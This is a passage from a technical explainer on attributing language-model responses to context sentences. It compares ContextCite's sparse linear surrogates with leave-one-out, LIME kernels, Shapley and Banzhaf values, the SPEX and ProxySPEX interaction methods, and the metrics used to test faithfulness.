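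In the paper's main example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and the surrogate was fitted to 32 masks. Two sentences had most of the influence. Plotting the answer's actual log-odds under random masks against the surrogate's predictions gave four clusters, one for each combination of those two sentences being present or absent. Removing both sentences lowered the log-odds by about the sum of the drops from removing each alone, so a linear surrogate described this case well.

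Log-odds suit a linear model because they have no limits and because they turn multiplication into addition. If two sentences each multiply the odds of the response by ten, each adds 2.3 to the log-odds, and together they add 4.6. The same two sentences might each raise the probability f from 0.01 to 0.09 alone but to 0.50 together, and no set of linear weights fits those probabilities.

A linear surrogate is also convenient because its weights are the scores. A decision tree could represent more complicated behaviour, but would need another rule to divide its predictions among the sentences.

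One set of runs is enough for the whole response, because explaining another statement only requires repeating the regression with different targets.

The size of the scores depends heavily on the statement being explained. For one sentence of a news summary, the four highest weights were 34.3, 19.1, 18.4 and 10.8. A long sentence with specific wording becomes far less probable when deletions remove the text it paraphrases. When Llama-3-8B was given a Wikipedia article and answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, the highest weight was only 0.04, so the surrogate attributes that answer to no sentence. The model may have learned the answer in training, or the article may mention the party so often that nearly every shortened version still does. Scores can therefore be compared only when they are for the same statement.

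### Why 32 runs can be enough for 98 sentences

A linear surrogate for 98 sentences has 99 unknowns, counting the intercept b. 32 masks give only 32 equations, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and most of them predict new masks badly. Ordinary least squares provides no way to choose among them. LASSO favours weights with a small total absolute size, which usually means a few large weights and many zeros, so it is suitable when only a few sentences matter.

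Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether that is true. They took 1,000 examples each from CNN DailyMail, where the model summarises a news article, and Natural Questions, where it answers a search query from a Wikipedia article. They split each response into statements, deleted the context sentences one at a time, and counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. The number of relevant sentences was often small, even in contexts with many sentences (the Natural Questions contexts average 103). They then fitted surrogates with LASSO and with ordinary least squares and measured the prediction error on masks not used to fit either one. LASSO needed only a few masks to give an accurate surrogate, fewer than least squares needed.

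They use a theorem from high-dimensional statistics to explain why a small number of runs is enough. If k of the d sentences have non-zero weights, the number of runs needed is of order k log d, so it grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter but very slowly with the length of the context.

A rough calculation shows where this comes from. An irrelevant sentence's presence will correlate with the log-odds by pure chance, typically by about 1/√n in one direction or the other. With 32 masks that is 0.18, but the largest of nearly a hundred such chance correlations is about 0.5. If two sentences share all the influence equally, each of them correlates with the log-odds at 1/√2, or about 0.7, and stands out. Four sentences with equal influence each correlate at only 0.5, and irrelevant sentences can then outrank them. In general the largest chance correlation is about √(2 ln d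 / n), while k equally influential sentences each correlate at 1/√k. Setting the two equal gives

n ≈ 2k ln d

| Sentences that matter (k) | Sentences in the context (d) | Runs needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 18 |
| 4 | 98 | 37 |
| 10 | 98 | 92 |
| 4 | 980 | 55 |

ContextCite needs only 50% more runs for a context ten times as long. But if a statement draws on ten sentences of a 98-sentence context, ContextCite needs about as many runs as leave-one-out, which takes 99. A summary sentence that condenses several paragraphs may well draw on that many.

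The argument requires most weights to be close to zero, and the evidence for this is less direct than it seems. A sentence that changes the probability by a factor of 1.2 counts as irrelevant in the test. But forty such sentences together make the log-odds vary more from mask to mask than one sentence with a factor of two does, and this variation acts as noise in the regression. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also counted relevant sentences by removing them from the full context, whereas the regression uses contexts with about half of the sentences missing. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one from the full context changes little, so neither counts as relevant. A random mask often leaves only one of the two, so both get a non-zero weight in the regression. The k that applies to the regression can therefore be larger than the number of sentences they counted as relevant.

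The log-odds must also be roughly additive, because any joint effect that the linear model can't represent acts as additional noise. Finally, the presence of one sentence must not predict the presence of another, and independent coin flips ensure this.

Single words meet these conditions less well than sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words instead of sentences on DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage, the scores predicted the effect of random deletions less accurately. They suggest that a statement depends on many individual words, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

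### Scores from half-empty contexts

Uniform masks almost always keep about half of the context. With 200 sentences, the number kept has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √(200 × ¼), or about 7, so 95% of masks keep between 86 and 114. Masks that keep 190 or more practically never occur. The surrogate therefore describes how the model behaves when about half of its context is missing, but the user wants to know about a response to the full prompt.

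In the footbridge example, deleting s2, the sentence about the council's plan, lowers the log-odds of the "1974" answer from 0.41 to −3.89. Deleting s1 lowers them to −0.62, because the "it" in s2 then has no referent. Suppose that once s2 is gone, deleting s1 makes no difference. Leave-one-out, measured in log-odds, gives s1 a score of 1.03. But s2 is absent from half of all random masks, and in those s1 has no effect, so a linear fit over all combinations gives s1 only half as much, 0.52. The score of s2 also falls, from 4.30 to 3.79, because deleting s2 has less effect when s1 is already gone. The fitted surrogate predicts a probability of 0.54 for the complete context, where the true value is 0.60, because the procedure doesn't require the surrogate to be exact for the full prompt.

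Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate is global, meaning that it approximates the model's behaviour under arbitrary deletions, and they report that it is still often accurate. They measure that accuracy on random masks, which also remove about half the sentences. A surrogate can be accurate on those masks and still be somewhat wrong about the effect of removing one sentence from the full context.

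Keeping more sentences in each mask would bring the fit closer to the original prompt. Ilyas and colleagues use nearly the same estimator in their 2022 work on training data, but they fix the share of examples to remove instead of drawing masks uniformly. If each of 200 sentences stays with probability 0.95, a typical mask lacks only ten of them. But each sentence is then absent from only about one mask in 20. With 32 masks, about 39 of the 200 sentences would never be absent, so the runs would provide no information about their effects. Matching the precision of uniform masks would take about five times as many runs if the noise were the same. Fewer may be enough, because the model's behaviour may be closer to linear when little is missing.

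Rezaee and colleagues compared a sentence-level version of LIME with leave-one-out on WikiBio, where the model writes a short biography from a list of facts. LIME's top sentence was among leave-one-out's top two in 76% of cases, and leave-one-out's top sentence was among LIME's top two in 63%. In such short prompts, the two methods usually give high scores to the same sentences, but their top sentences quite often differ.

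### What the kernel does in a long context

Ribeiro and colleagues used the kernel to keep the fit local by giving masks far from the original input little weight in the regression. Whether this works depends on the distance measure.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) analyses a kernel that weights each mask by how many units it removes. A mask that removes m units gets the weight exp(−m/σ²), so with a width of σ = 0.25 each missing unit multiplies the weight by e^−16, about one ten-millionth. A uniformly random mask over d units removes about d/2 of them, so its weight is around exp(−8d), or about 10^−70 for d = 20. Masks that remove at most one unit get usable weights, but for d = 20 they make up only 2 in 100,000 uniform masks.

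The usual implementation of LIME for text measures distance by the angle between the mask and the all-ones mask. Mardaoui and Garreau show that the weight then depends only on the share t of words removed:

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν² ), with ν = 0.25 by default

The table applies both formulas to a context of 200 sentences.

| Sentences removed | Weight, counting missing units | Weight, by angle |
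|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−7 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3 × 10^−70 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10^−695 | 0.50 |
| 190 | 10^−1320 | 0.01 |

A computer's standard number format rounds a weight of 10^−695 to zero, so a regression that combined uniform masks with the counting kernel would have no data left. The angle-based weights don't vanish as the context grows, but they aren't very local, since a context missing half of its sentences still gets half the weight of the full one. Nearly all uniform masks keep about half of the sentences and therefore get similar weights, so the kernel hardly changes the fit.

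LIME's sampling therefore affects locality more than this kernel does. LIME first draws the number of words to remove, with every number equally likely, and then chooses which ones, rather than deciding on each word independently. With 200 units, one sample in 20 removes ten or fewer. LIME's default of 5,000 samples includes about 250 of these, but 32 runs include only one or two.

Tan and colleagues propose building the kernel into the sampling. Under the counting kernel, every missing unit multiplies the weight by the same factor, so keeping each unit independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and weighting all samples equally has the same effect. With σ = 0.58, each sentence stays with probability 0.95, as in the example above. This makes the width much easier to interpret, because one can choose it by deciding how many sentences a typical mask should leave out.

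Otherwise the choice of the width ν is arbitrary, and it can matter a lot. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to set it. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative score when ν is about 0.1 and a positive one when ν is above 0.2.

### Getting a number when the model returns only text

When a model doesn't reveal token probabilities, the regression needs another target. Rezaee and colleagues built two versions of sentence-level LIME that differ only in the target. Both sample up to 1,000 masks for prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences, weight them with an angle-based kernel, and fit the surrogate by LASSO, choosing the penalty by cross-validation. For models that reveal token probabilities, the target is the log-probability of the chosen response sentence. For models that return only text, the target is a score of how far a new response, generated from the shortened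 prompt, has degraded from the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' similarity measures can also serve as the target for these models.

If the user's question is yes-or-no, one can count answers instead. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an interactive tool, requests ten responses for each mask. The user defines a rule that marks each response as true or false, for example by whether it contains the word "no" or entails a given statement, and the target is the share of true responses. CafGa then estimates the scores with Kernel SHAP, a variant of LIME whose kernel is chosen so that the weights estimate Shapley values.

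A share measured from ten responses is always a multiple of 0.1. If it is 0 or 1, its log-odds are infinite, so one has to fit the share itself or adjust these extreme values before taking log-odds. Noise in each share affects the scores less than in leave-one-out, because every sentence's score is calculated from all the masks.

Random deletion can also reveal influence that leave-one-out misses. Removing one sentence from the full prompt may lower the model's confidence without changing the printed answer. When about half of the other sentences are also missing, the answer may already be close to changing, and removing that sentence can then change it. The masks in which this happens give the sentence a positive weight.

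This method takes much more computation, though, because the model must generate new text for every mask. The software library behind CafGa uses up to 2,048 masks plus two per unit, so 20 units with ten responses each would take about 20,900 requests. Boyle and colleagues therefore limit the number of masks in the interactive version to what the model can answer in a reasonable time, which makes the scores less precise.

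### Choosing the units along the way

MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, needs fewer masks for long documents because it scores large units first and then splits the important ones. Boyle and colleagues describe it as splitting only the highest-scoring unit at each level. For a document of 40 paragraphs with ten sentences each, this procedure would score the 40 paragraphs and then the ten sentences of the highest-scoring one, rather than all 400 sentences.

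Boyle and colleagues object that MExGen can miss important text in units it doesn't split. The risk is greatest when a paragraph contains sentences with opposite effects. If one sentence adds 3 to the log-odds and its neighbour subtracts 3, the paragraph's score is about zero, so MExGen never splits it to score the sentences separately.

CafGa lets the user decide how to group the text into units. In one example, GPT-4o-mini was asked whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer, and correctly advised against it. With sentences as units, the two highest scores went to a sentence about the restaurant and one about the customer's dislike of raw meat. The user wanted to know whether the model had used the fact that steak tartare was the only dish on offer. She made phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "only dish" separate units, and these received high scores.

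The explanation's fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96. CafGa measures fidelity by deleting the top-scoring units first and tracking how the answer changes. Some of the increase probably comes from how fidelity is measured, because the measure counts the share of words removed, and smaller units let one delete the decisive words without the rest of their sentence.

Boyle and colleagues also asked four machine-learning practitioners to choose the most helpful of three explanations in ten cases each. They chose the explanations that people had made with CafGa 64% of the time, those from MExGen 28%, and those from PartitionSHAP, another automatic method, 8%. This is evidence that people find hand-made units easier to read, but not that the scores describe the model more accurately, because the practitioners couldn't see what the model had used.

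### Do repeated runs give the same scores?

Two runs of a LIME-style method draw different masks and so give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that sampling around the input makes LIME's explanations uncertain and advised users to take this into account.

Ribeiro and colleagues expected the kernel to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but Tan and colleagues found that a narrow kernel makes it less robust. They explained image classifications with ten different random seeds and compared the 20 highest-scoring regions. With a kernel width of 0.25, two runs shared on average only about 11 of their top 20 regions, even with more than 2,000 samples. Removing the kernel made the scores more stable. LIME's standard implementation also penalises large weights in the fitted model. When the kernel gives nearly all samples negligible weight, this penalty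 dominates the fit, so the scores all lie near zero and chance determines their order.

Their own sampling scheme gave stable scores with only 200 to 400 samples, but this may mean very little at this width. Their formula keeps each region with a probability of 0.9999999, so several hundred samples would almost certainly all be the unaltered image. A regression on identical images gives the same scores every time, regardless of how much each region matters. The comparison is more convincing at a width of 1, where the formula removes about a quarter of the regions and the scheme still needed fewer samples than LIME for similar stability.

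ContextCite has no kernel, so its scores vary between runs mainly because it uses few masks. The order of similar scores is especially uncertain. In one example, Llama-3-8B was asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. It named Steven Wilson, and the top four sentences scored 1.82, 1.79, 1.71 and 1.46. The answer needs both facts, and different sentences supply them, which would explain why several score highly. But a new set of masks could easily reorder them, and a user who reads only the top sentence might miss half of the evidence.

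One can estimate this uncertainty without running the model again by drawing masks with replacement from those already scored, refitting the surrogate, and repeating this a few hundred times. If a sentence stays near the top in almost every refit, its rank doesn't depend on just a few masks. If the top sentence keeps changing, more masks are needed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also suggest setting aside a few masks and checking whether the surrogate predicts their results. This can reveal a poor fit even when the sentence scores barely change from one run to the next.

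## What happens when sentences repeat or depend on one another?

Leave-one-out scores two sentences at zero each if either one alone is enough to produce the answer, and it counts the same effect twice if the model needs both. Two invented contexts show why. In both, the question is when the Harlow footbridge opened, and the model answers 1931.

- In the duplicate case, the sentences are "The Harlow footbridge opened in 1931" and "Walkers have used the Harlow footbridge since it opened in 1931."
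- In the joint case, they are "The Harlow footbridge opened in the year Ada Finch became mayor" and "Ada Finch became mayor in 1931."

Suppose the log-odds of the answer are 2 (a probability of 0.88) when the prompt contains the information needed to answer, and −4 (a probability of 0.02) when it doesn't.

| Sentences kept | Log-odds, duplicate case | Log-odds, joint case |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 |
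| Only the first | 2 | −4 |
| Only the second | 2 | −4 |
| Neither | −4 | −4 |

In the duplicate case, deleting either sentence alone leaves the log-odds unchanged, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. A user might wrongly conclude that the model answered from memory. In the joint case, each score is 6, for a total of 12, although deleting both sentences lowers the log-odds by only 6.

A linear surrogate fitted to all four masks gives each sentence a weight of 3 in both the duplicate and joint cases. Each weight is the average log-odds with the sentence minus the average without it, which is 2 − (−1) in the duplicate case and −1 − (−4) in the joint case. Only the intercepts differ, at −2.5 and −5.5. In both cases, the surrogate's predictions are off by 1.5 on every mask. For example, it predicts 3.5 for the full context in the duplicate case, but the true value is 2.

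So the surrogate finds the duplicated evidence that leave-one-out misses, but a user who sees the scores 3 and 3 can't tell whether the sentences are duplicates or work jointly. The difference matters when correcting the answer. If 1931 is wrong, removing one sentence stops the model from giving that date in the joint case but has no effect in the duplicate case.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are sentences and the proceeds are the log-odds of the response. Start with an empty context, add the sentences one at a time in some order, and record how much each one changes the log-odds when it arrives. A sentence's Shapley value is its average change over all d! possible orders. An equivalent formula is

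φi = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( g(S and si) − g(S) )

where S runs over every set of sentences that doesn't contain si, and g(S) is the log-odds when only the sentences in S remain.

In the duplicate case, the sentence that comes first adds 6 and the other adds 0. In the joint case, the first adds 0 and the second adds 6. Each sentence comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 3 in both cases.

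Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with these four properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the log-odds of the full context minus those of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two sentences that always have the same effect get the same score.
- Null player: a sentence that never changes anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if the target is the sum of two quantities, each score is the sum of the scores for the two.

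The result in the example follows from efficiency and symmetry alone. The total to divide is 6 and the two sentences are interchangeable, so each must get 3 in both cases. Running the model more times can't help tell the two cases apart, because their exact Shapley values are the same.

A context of 98 sentences has about 10^154 orders, so in practice one estimates the values from a random sample of them. The permutation estimator draws an order, runs the model after adding each sentence, and averages the changes over many orders. Each order takes d − 1 new runs, because all orders share the runs on the empty and full contexts. With 98 sentences, 100 orders take 9,702 runs, including the two shared ones. In the duplicate case each order gives a sentence either 6 or 0, so the standard error after 100 orders is 0.3. The two cases differ within each order, in whether the 6 comes when the first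 or the second of the two sentences is added, but averaging discards this information. *TracLLM* uses a faster search based on Shapley values for long contexts.

Lundberg and Lee introduced Kernel SHAP, the variant of LIME that CafGa uses to estimate Shapley values, in 2017. It weights a mask that keeps k of the d sentences by

π(v) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, k) × k × (d − k) )

where C(d, k) is the number of masks that keep exactly k sentences. The weight is infinite for the full and empty contexts, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on those two. In both example cases it then predicts −1 for a context with one sentence, which is wrong by 3 each time.

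For 100 sentences, over a third of the remaining weight is on masks that keep or remove at most three sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared this weighting with their own method, ContextCite, which weights all masks equally. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest consistently changed the response more than deleting those ranked highest under the other weighting, especially when both methods used few masks.

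### Uniform masks and the Banzhaf value

Regression on uniformly random masks estimates a different average, the Banzhaf value. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used it in the 1960s to measure the power of voters. For a sentence si it is

βi = (1 / 2^(d−1)) × Σ ( g(S and si) − g(S) )

with S again running over every set of the other sentences. As in the two-sentence example, the least-squares weight of si is the average log-odds with si minus the average without it. Pairing each mask that keeps si with the otherwise identical mask that removes it turns this difference into the formula above. In their experiments, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, compute Banzhaf values by regression on uniform masks. ContextCite's weights are therefore estimates of Banzhaf values, which LASSO shrinks slightly.

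The Banzhaf value weights every mask equally, so it mostly reflects contexts that are about half full, whereas the Shapley value weights every context size equally. They agree for two sentences but differ when a fact appears in more than two, as it can in search results. If any one of m copies is enough, a copy matters under a random mask (Banzhaf) only when all the others are missing, which has probability 1/2^(m−1). In a random order (Shapley), it matters only if it comes before the other copies, which has probability 1/m. The table gives each copy's score when the fact is worth 6 in total.

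| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

With ten copies, ContextCite misses the evidence almost as completely as leave-one-out does. Its LASSO penalty lowers each weight by about 0.04, so it would set all ten to zero. Checking the surrogate on a few held-out masks would probably not reveal the problem, because only one mask in 1,024 removes all ten copies, and a set of 32 has about a 3% chance of including one. On all the other masks, the surrogate correctly predicts that the answer stays likely.

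One remedy is to treat sentences that state the same fact as one unit, which then scores 6 under all three methods. This requires finding the copies first, and they may be worded differently. A model's own reasoning can also create similar duplication when it repeats an idea from the context.

### Adding an interaction term

A surrogate can distinguish the duplicate case from the joint case if it includes a term for the two sentences together:

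g(v) = b + w1v1 + w2v2 + u v1v2

The four measurements determine the interaction u:

u = g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0)

In the duplicate case this is 2 − 2 − 2 − 4 = −6, and in the joint case it is 2 + 4 + 4 − 4 = +6. A negative interaction means the sentences partly replace each other, and a positive one means their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. In a longer context, u can depend on which other sentences are present. Averaging u over all sets of the other sentences gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

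Kang and colleagues explained why a model described a photo as "A dog playing with a basketball." They found positive interactions between image regions showing the dog and those showing the ball, and negative interactions between different parts of the dog.

The value of an interaction depends on the scale. Suppose the log-odds are 0 without either of two sentences, 3 with either one alone and 6 with both. The interaction is zero in log-odds but −0.60 in log-probability, because the probability is already 0.95 with one sentence and has little room to rise. For short, confident answers, log-probabilities can therefore make two sentences look redundant even when their effects on the log-odds add up.

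Measuring every interaction soon takes too many model runs. A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and 152,096 triples, and each needs at least one more run.

### How SPEX finds interactions without testing every set

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, relies on the assumption that only a few interactions are large and that each involves only a few units. It rewrites the model's output as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each set T of sentences:

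g(v) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^(number of sentences in T that v keeps)

In the two-sentence example, each single sentence has a coefficient of −1.5 in both cases. The pair has a coefficient of −1.5 in the duplicate case and +1.5 in the joint case. The linear surrogate has no pair term, so it was off by exactly 1.5. Multiplying the coefficient F(T) by (−2)^|T| gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which for the pair is 4 × (−1.5) = −6 in the duplicate case and 4 × 1.5 = +6 in the joint case.

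To find the large coefficients, SPEX proceeds as follows:

1. Choose eight random, overlapping groups of sentences. Flipping whole groups in or out of the context in every combination gives 2^8 = 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the model's outputs on these masks gives 256 sums, each of which combines many coefficients. Since large coefficients are rare, many of the sums contain just one.
2. Repeat the 256 runs with some additional sentences flipped. This reverses the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of the flipped sentences, and otherwise leaves it alone. The pattern of signs over several repeats identifies T. SPEX chooses the flips with a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, so it can still identify T if small coefficients make a few signs wrong.
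3. Do all of this for three independent choices of groups. Once a coefficient is known, subtract it from every sum that contains it. A sum that had two large coefficients may then have only one, which SPEX can identify in turn. Repeat until no new coefficients appear.
4. Use the coefficients as the surrogate, and convert them to Banzhaf values, Shapley values or interactions.

For 93 to 215 units, this takes 40 repeats on top of the original runs, so the total is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model runs. Using four groups instead of eight lowers the total to 1,968, but the surrogate can recover fewer interactions.

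Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 100 HotpotQA questions with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used 10,000 random masks to measure how well each surrogate predicted the response's log-perplexity, which is its average negative log-probability per token. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Sentences in the context | Linear surrogate | Linear surrogate plus all pairs | SPEX |
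|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.53 | Not feasible | 0.63 |

The linear results are about what one would expect if answers depend on two or three sentences jointly. In the two-sentence example, the best linear surrogate has an R² of 0.67 in both cases. When an answer requires k sentences at once, the highest R² a linear surrogate can reach is k / (2^k − 1), which is 0.43 for three. A lack of data doesn't explain the linear results, because all the surrogates had tens of thousands of masks. Pairs account for nearly all of SPEX's advantage in the two middle rows, so the more complicated search gained little there.

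Shapley values did much worse, with an R² that was at most 0.23 and was negative in two of the four groups. This is partly because Shapley values have to add up to the full effect, whereas Banzhaf values give the best linear predictions over uniform masks.

These results may overstate how badly ContextCite's surrogate fits the same questions. Kang and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answers and used log-perplexity, which can create interactions absent in log-odds. They also replaced sentences with "unknown" tokens instead of deleting them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that such tokens make text very unusual input for an instruction-tuned model, so some of the interactions may come from the replacement.

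In one context of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the same three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions how much such agreement proves, since the annotations list the sentences without describing how they combine. It also notes that SPEX has results on only a handful of datasets.

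### How ProxySPEX uses fewer runs

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten. They observed that when a set of units has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, over 80% of the subsets with one unit fewer also had coefficients among the largest.

The two-sentence example has this structure, since the coefficients of the single sentences and the pair all have size 1.5. More generally, it holds whenever any one of several sentences is enough or the model needs all of them. ProxySPEX makes use of it in four steps:

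1. Draw uniformly random masks and run the model on each, as ContextCite does.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to the results. These are a sum of many decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. One tree is enough for the duplicate case: if the first sentence is present, predict 2; if not, predict 2 when the second is present and −4 when it is missing.
3. Convert each tree into Fourier coefficients with an exact formula, add them up, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the film-review and image-caption tests. The tree above gives −1.5 for the pair, and so an interaction of −6.
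4. If it improves predictions in cross-validation, re-estimate the chosen coefficients by regression on the original runs.

Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times d log2 d masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 sentences. Across four datasets, including HotpotQA, ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO. As they added masks, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO had stopped. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger numbers of masks.

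The tenfold saving comes from the film reviews and image captions, where total time fell only about threefold and fivefold. The method also did poorly in simulations where large interactions had no large subsets. Ordinary textual evidence seems unlikely to work this way, because each sentence would need to have no effect on average and matter only in combination with others.

Even 1,300 runs are a lot for someone checking a single answer. To distinguish the two cases with fewer runs, one can fit a linear surrogate first, then delete its two highest-scoring sentences, each alone and then both together. In the duplicate case the log-odds fall only when both are missing, while in the joint case deleting either one lowers them as much as deleting both. This takes three runs beyond those used to fit the surrogate, but it can't find evidence that the surrogate missed, such as a fact stated ten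 times.

### How common are strong interactions?

Evidence suggests that sentences supporting the same claim often interact. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) examines 325 groups of two premises and a claim from argumentative essays. It estimates how much of the information about the claim each premise carries on its own (redundancy) and how much is available only from the two together (synergy).

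| Model | Synergy, bits per token | Redundancy, bits per token | Groups with positive synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 0.321 | 0.633 | 81.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.208 | 0.174 | 99.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.301 | 95.4% |

Redundancy was 5 to 38 times as high as it was for premises from different essays. In the standard form of this analysis, synergy minus redundancy equals the average interaction term in log-probability. If that form applies here, a typical pair of premises resembles the duplicate case for the LLaMA model and the joint case for the other two, although the texts are the same. So reading the sentences may not be enough to predict how they interact in a particular model.

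These percentages don't apply to retrieved documents. Both premises were chosen because they support the claim, while most pairs of sentences in a long context are irrelevant to the answer. Positive synergy can also be very small.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. The researchers gradually reduced Llama-3.2-1B's attention to prompt tokens and described the change in output with a Taylor series. The higher-order terms, which include joint effects of several tokens, shrank as their theory requires. This suggests that complex joint effects are weak close to the full prompt, but the evidence comes from one small model, and pairs of sentences could still interact strongly. The method estimates leave-one-out scores, so in the duplicate case it would correctly return zero for both sentences and still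 miss the evidence they contain.

### Where a linear surrogate is good enough

Users of linear surrogates can reply that the effects of sentences often add up, as they nearly did in ContextCite's Antarctica example. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also plotted predicted against actual log-odds for random examples from CNN DailyMail, Natural Questions and TyDi QA. They used 256 masks for each surrogate and found the predictions broadly accurate.

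This is plausible for those tasks. Different sentences of a news article often supply different tokens of the summary. If one sentence supplies a name and another a sum of money, deleting either one mainly lowers the log-probability of the summary tokens it supplied, so the effects add. In Natural Questions and TyDi QA, a single sentence of the article often contains the answer.

Multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents, are less favourable, because the same few tokens of the answer depend on all of those facts. HotpotQA is not among the plotted datasets, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that their scores rank the effects of random deletions on it better than the other methods they tried. However, scores can rank these effects well even when sentences interact strongly. In the two-sentence example, the linear predictions have a rank correlation of 0.82 with the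 true values in both cases, even though the surrogate can't distinguish the two cases. DROP's questions are also difficult. With single words as units, Kang and colleagues' linear surrogates reached an R² of only 0.29 to 0.48 on them, against 0.48 to 0.67 for SPEX.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues themselves expect a linear surrogate to fail when many sources contain the same information. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds controlled amounts of redundancy to prompts containing instructions, a question and retrieved passages, and reports that methods that score each unit's separate effect fail when the context repeats itself. Search results are especially prone to this because news sites often reprint the same agency report. If that report contains an error, each copy may score near zero even though the copies together produced the answer.

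## How can one tell whether the scores are right?

Researchers test sentence scores mainly by removing sentences from the prompt and checking whether the scores predict how the response changes. Scores that predict this well are called faithful. Researchers have no true importance values to compare the scores with, so every test needs a substitute, and the choice of substitute often determines which method ranks best.

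### Tests that remove more text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the top-k log-probability drop. It deletes the k highest-scoring units together and measures how much less likely the response becomes:

drop(k) = log f(1, …, 1) − log f(v)

Here v is the mask that removes those k units and keeps everything else. A larger drop means the method found more influential units. The test does not check the scores of the other units or the order of the top k.

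The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores at once. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for methods that trace predictions back to training data. One draws m random masks, adds up the scores of the units that each mask keeps, and runs the model on each shortened context. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation ρ between these sums and the actual probabilities:

LDS = ρ( (w·v1, …, w·vm), (f(v1), …, f(vm)) )

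where w holds the method's scores. It is 1 if the scores put all the masks in the right order and about 0 if they are unrelated to the results. Only the order counts, so multiplying every score by ten leaves the LDS unchanged. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that a sentence with a weight of 2 really adds 2 to the log-odds.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency became standard measures for text classifiers through ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. For a set S of top-scoring units, they are

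comprehensiveness = f(full context) − f(context without S)

sufficiency = f(full context) − f(S alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model needs S. On the second measure, a value near zero means that S is enough on its own. The table shows both measures for a single sentence from the two invented contexts about the footbridge's opening date.

| Context | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
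|---|---|---|
| Duplicate case: each sentence gives the date | 0 | 0 |
| Joint case: the date follows only from both sentences | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A linear surrogate gives each of these sentences a weight of 3, whether it is a duplicate or half of a joint pair. Comprehensiveness, which tests whether a sentence is needed, and sufficiency, which tests whether it is enough on its own, distinguish the two cases. Either duplicate produces the effect alone, so removing one makes no difference, but a joint pair produces the effect only when both sentences are present.

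Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, replace the probability of the response with the accuracy of the model's answers:

utility = (accuracy with the top k alone − accuracy with no context) / gain

removal impact = (accuracy with the full context − accuracy without the top k) / gain

where the gain is the accuracy with the full context minus the accuracy with none. Paraphrase no longer matters, since a correct answer counts however the model words it. But the ratios are unstable when the context hardly helps. If it raises accuracy only from 60% to 62%, a change of one percentage point counts as half of the gain.

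Liu and colleagues wanted to approximate leave-one-out with less computation, so they treat the exact leave-one-out scores as the truth. Their outlier test selects the highly contributive units, and they use average precision to measure how near the top an approximation ranks them. For each highly contributive unit, they calculate the share of units ranked at or above it that are highly contributive, then average these shares. If there are two highly contributive units and a method ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75.

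### Each test favours a method

When k is 1, the log-probability drop is the leave-one-out score of the chosen sentence. Leave-one-out chooses the sentence with the largest score, so no method can beat it, which is why Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an oracle for this test.

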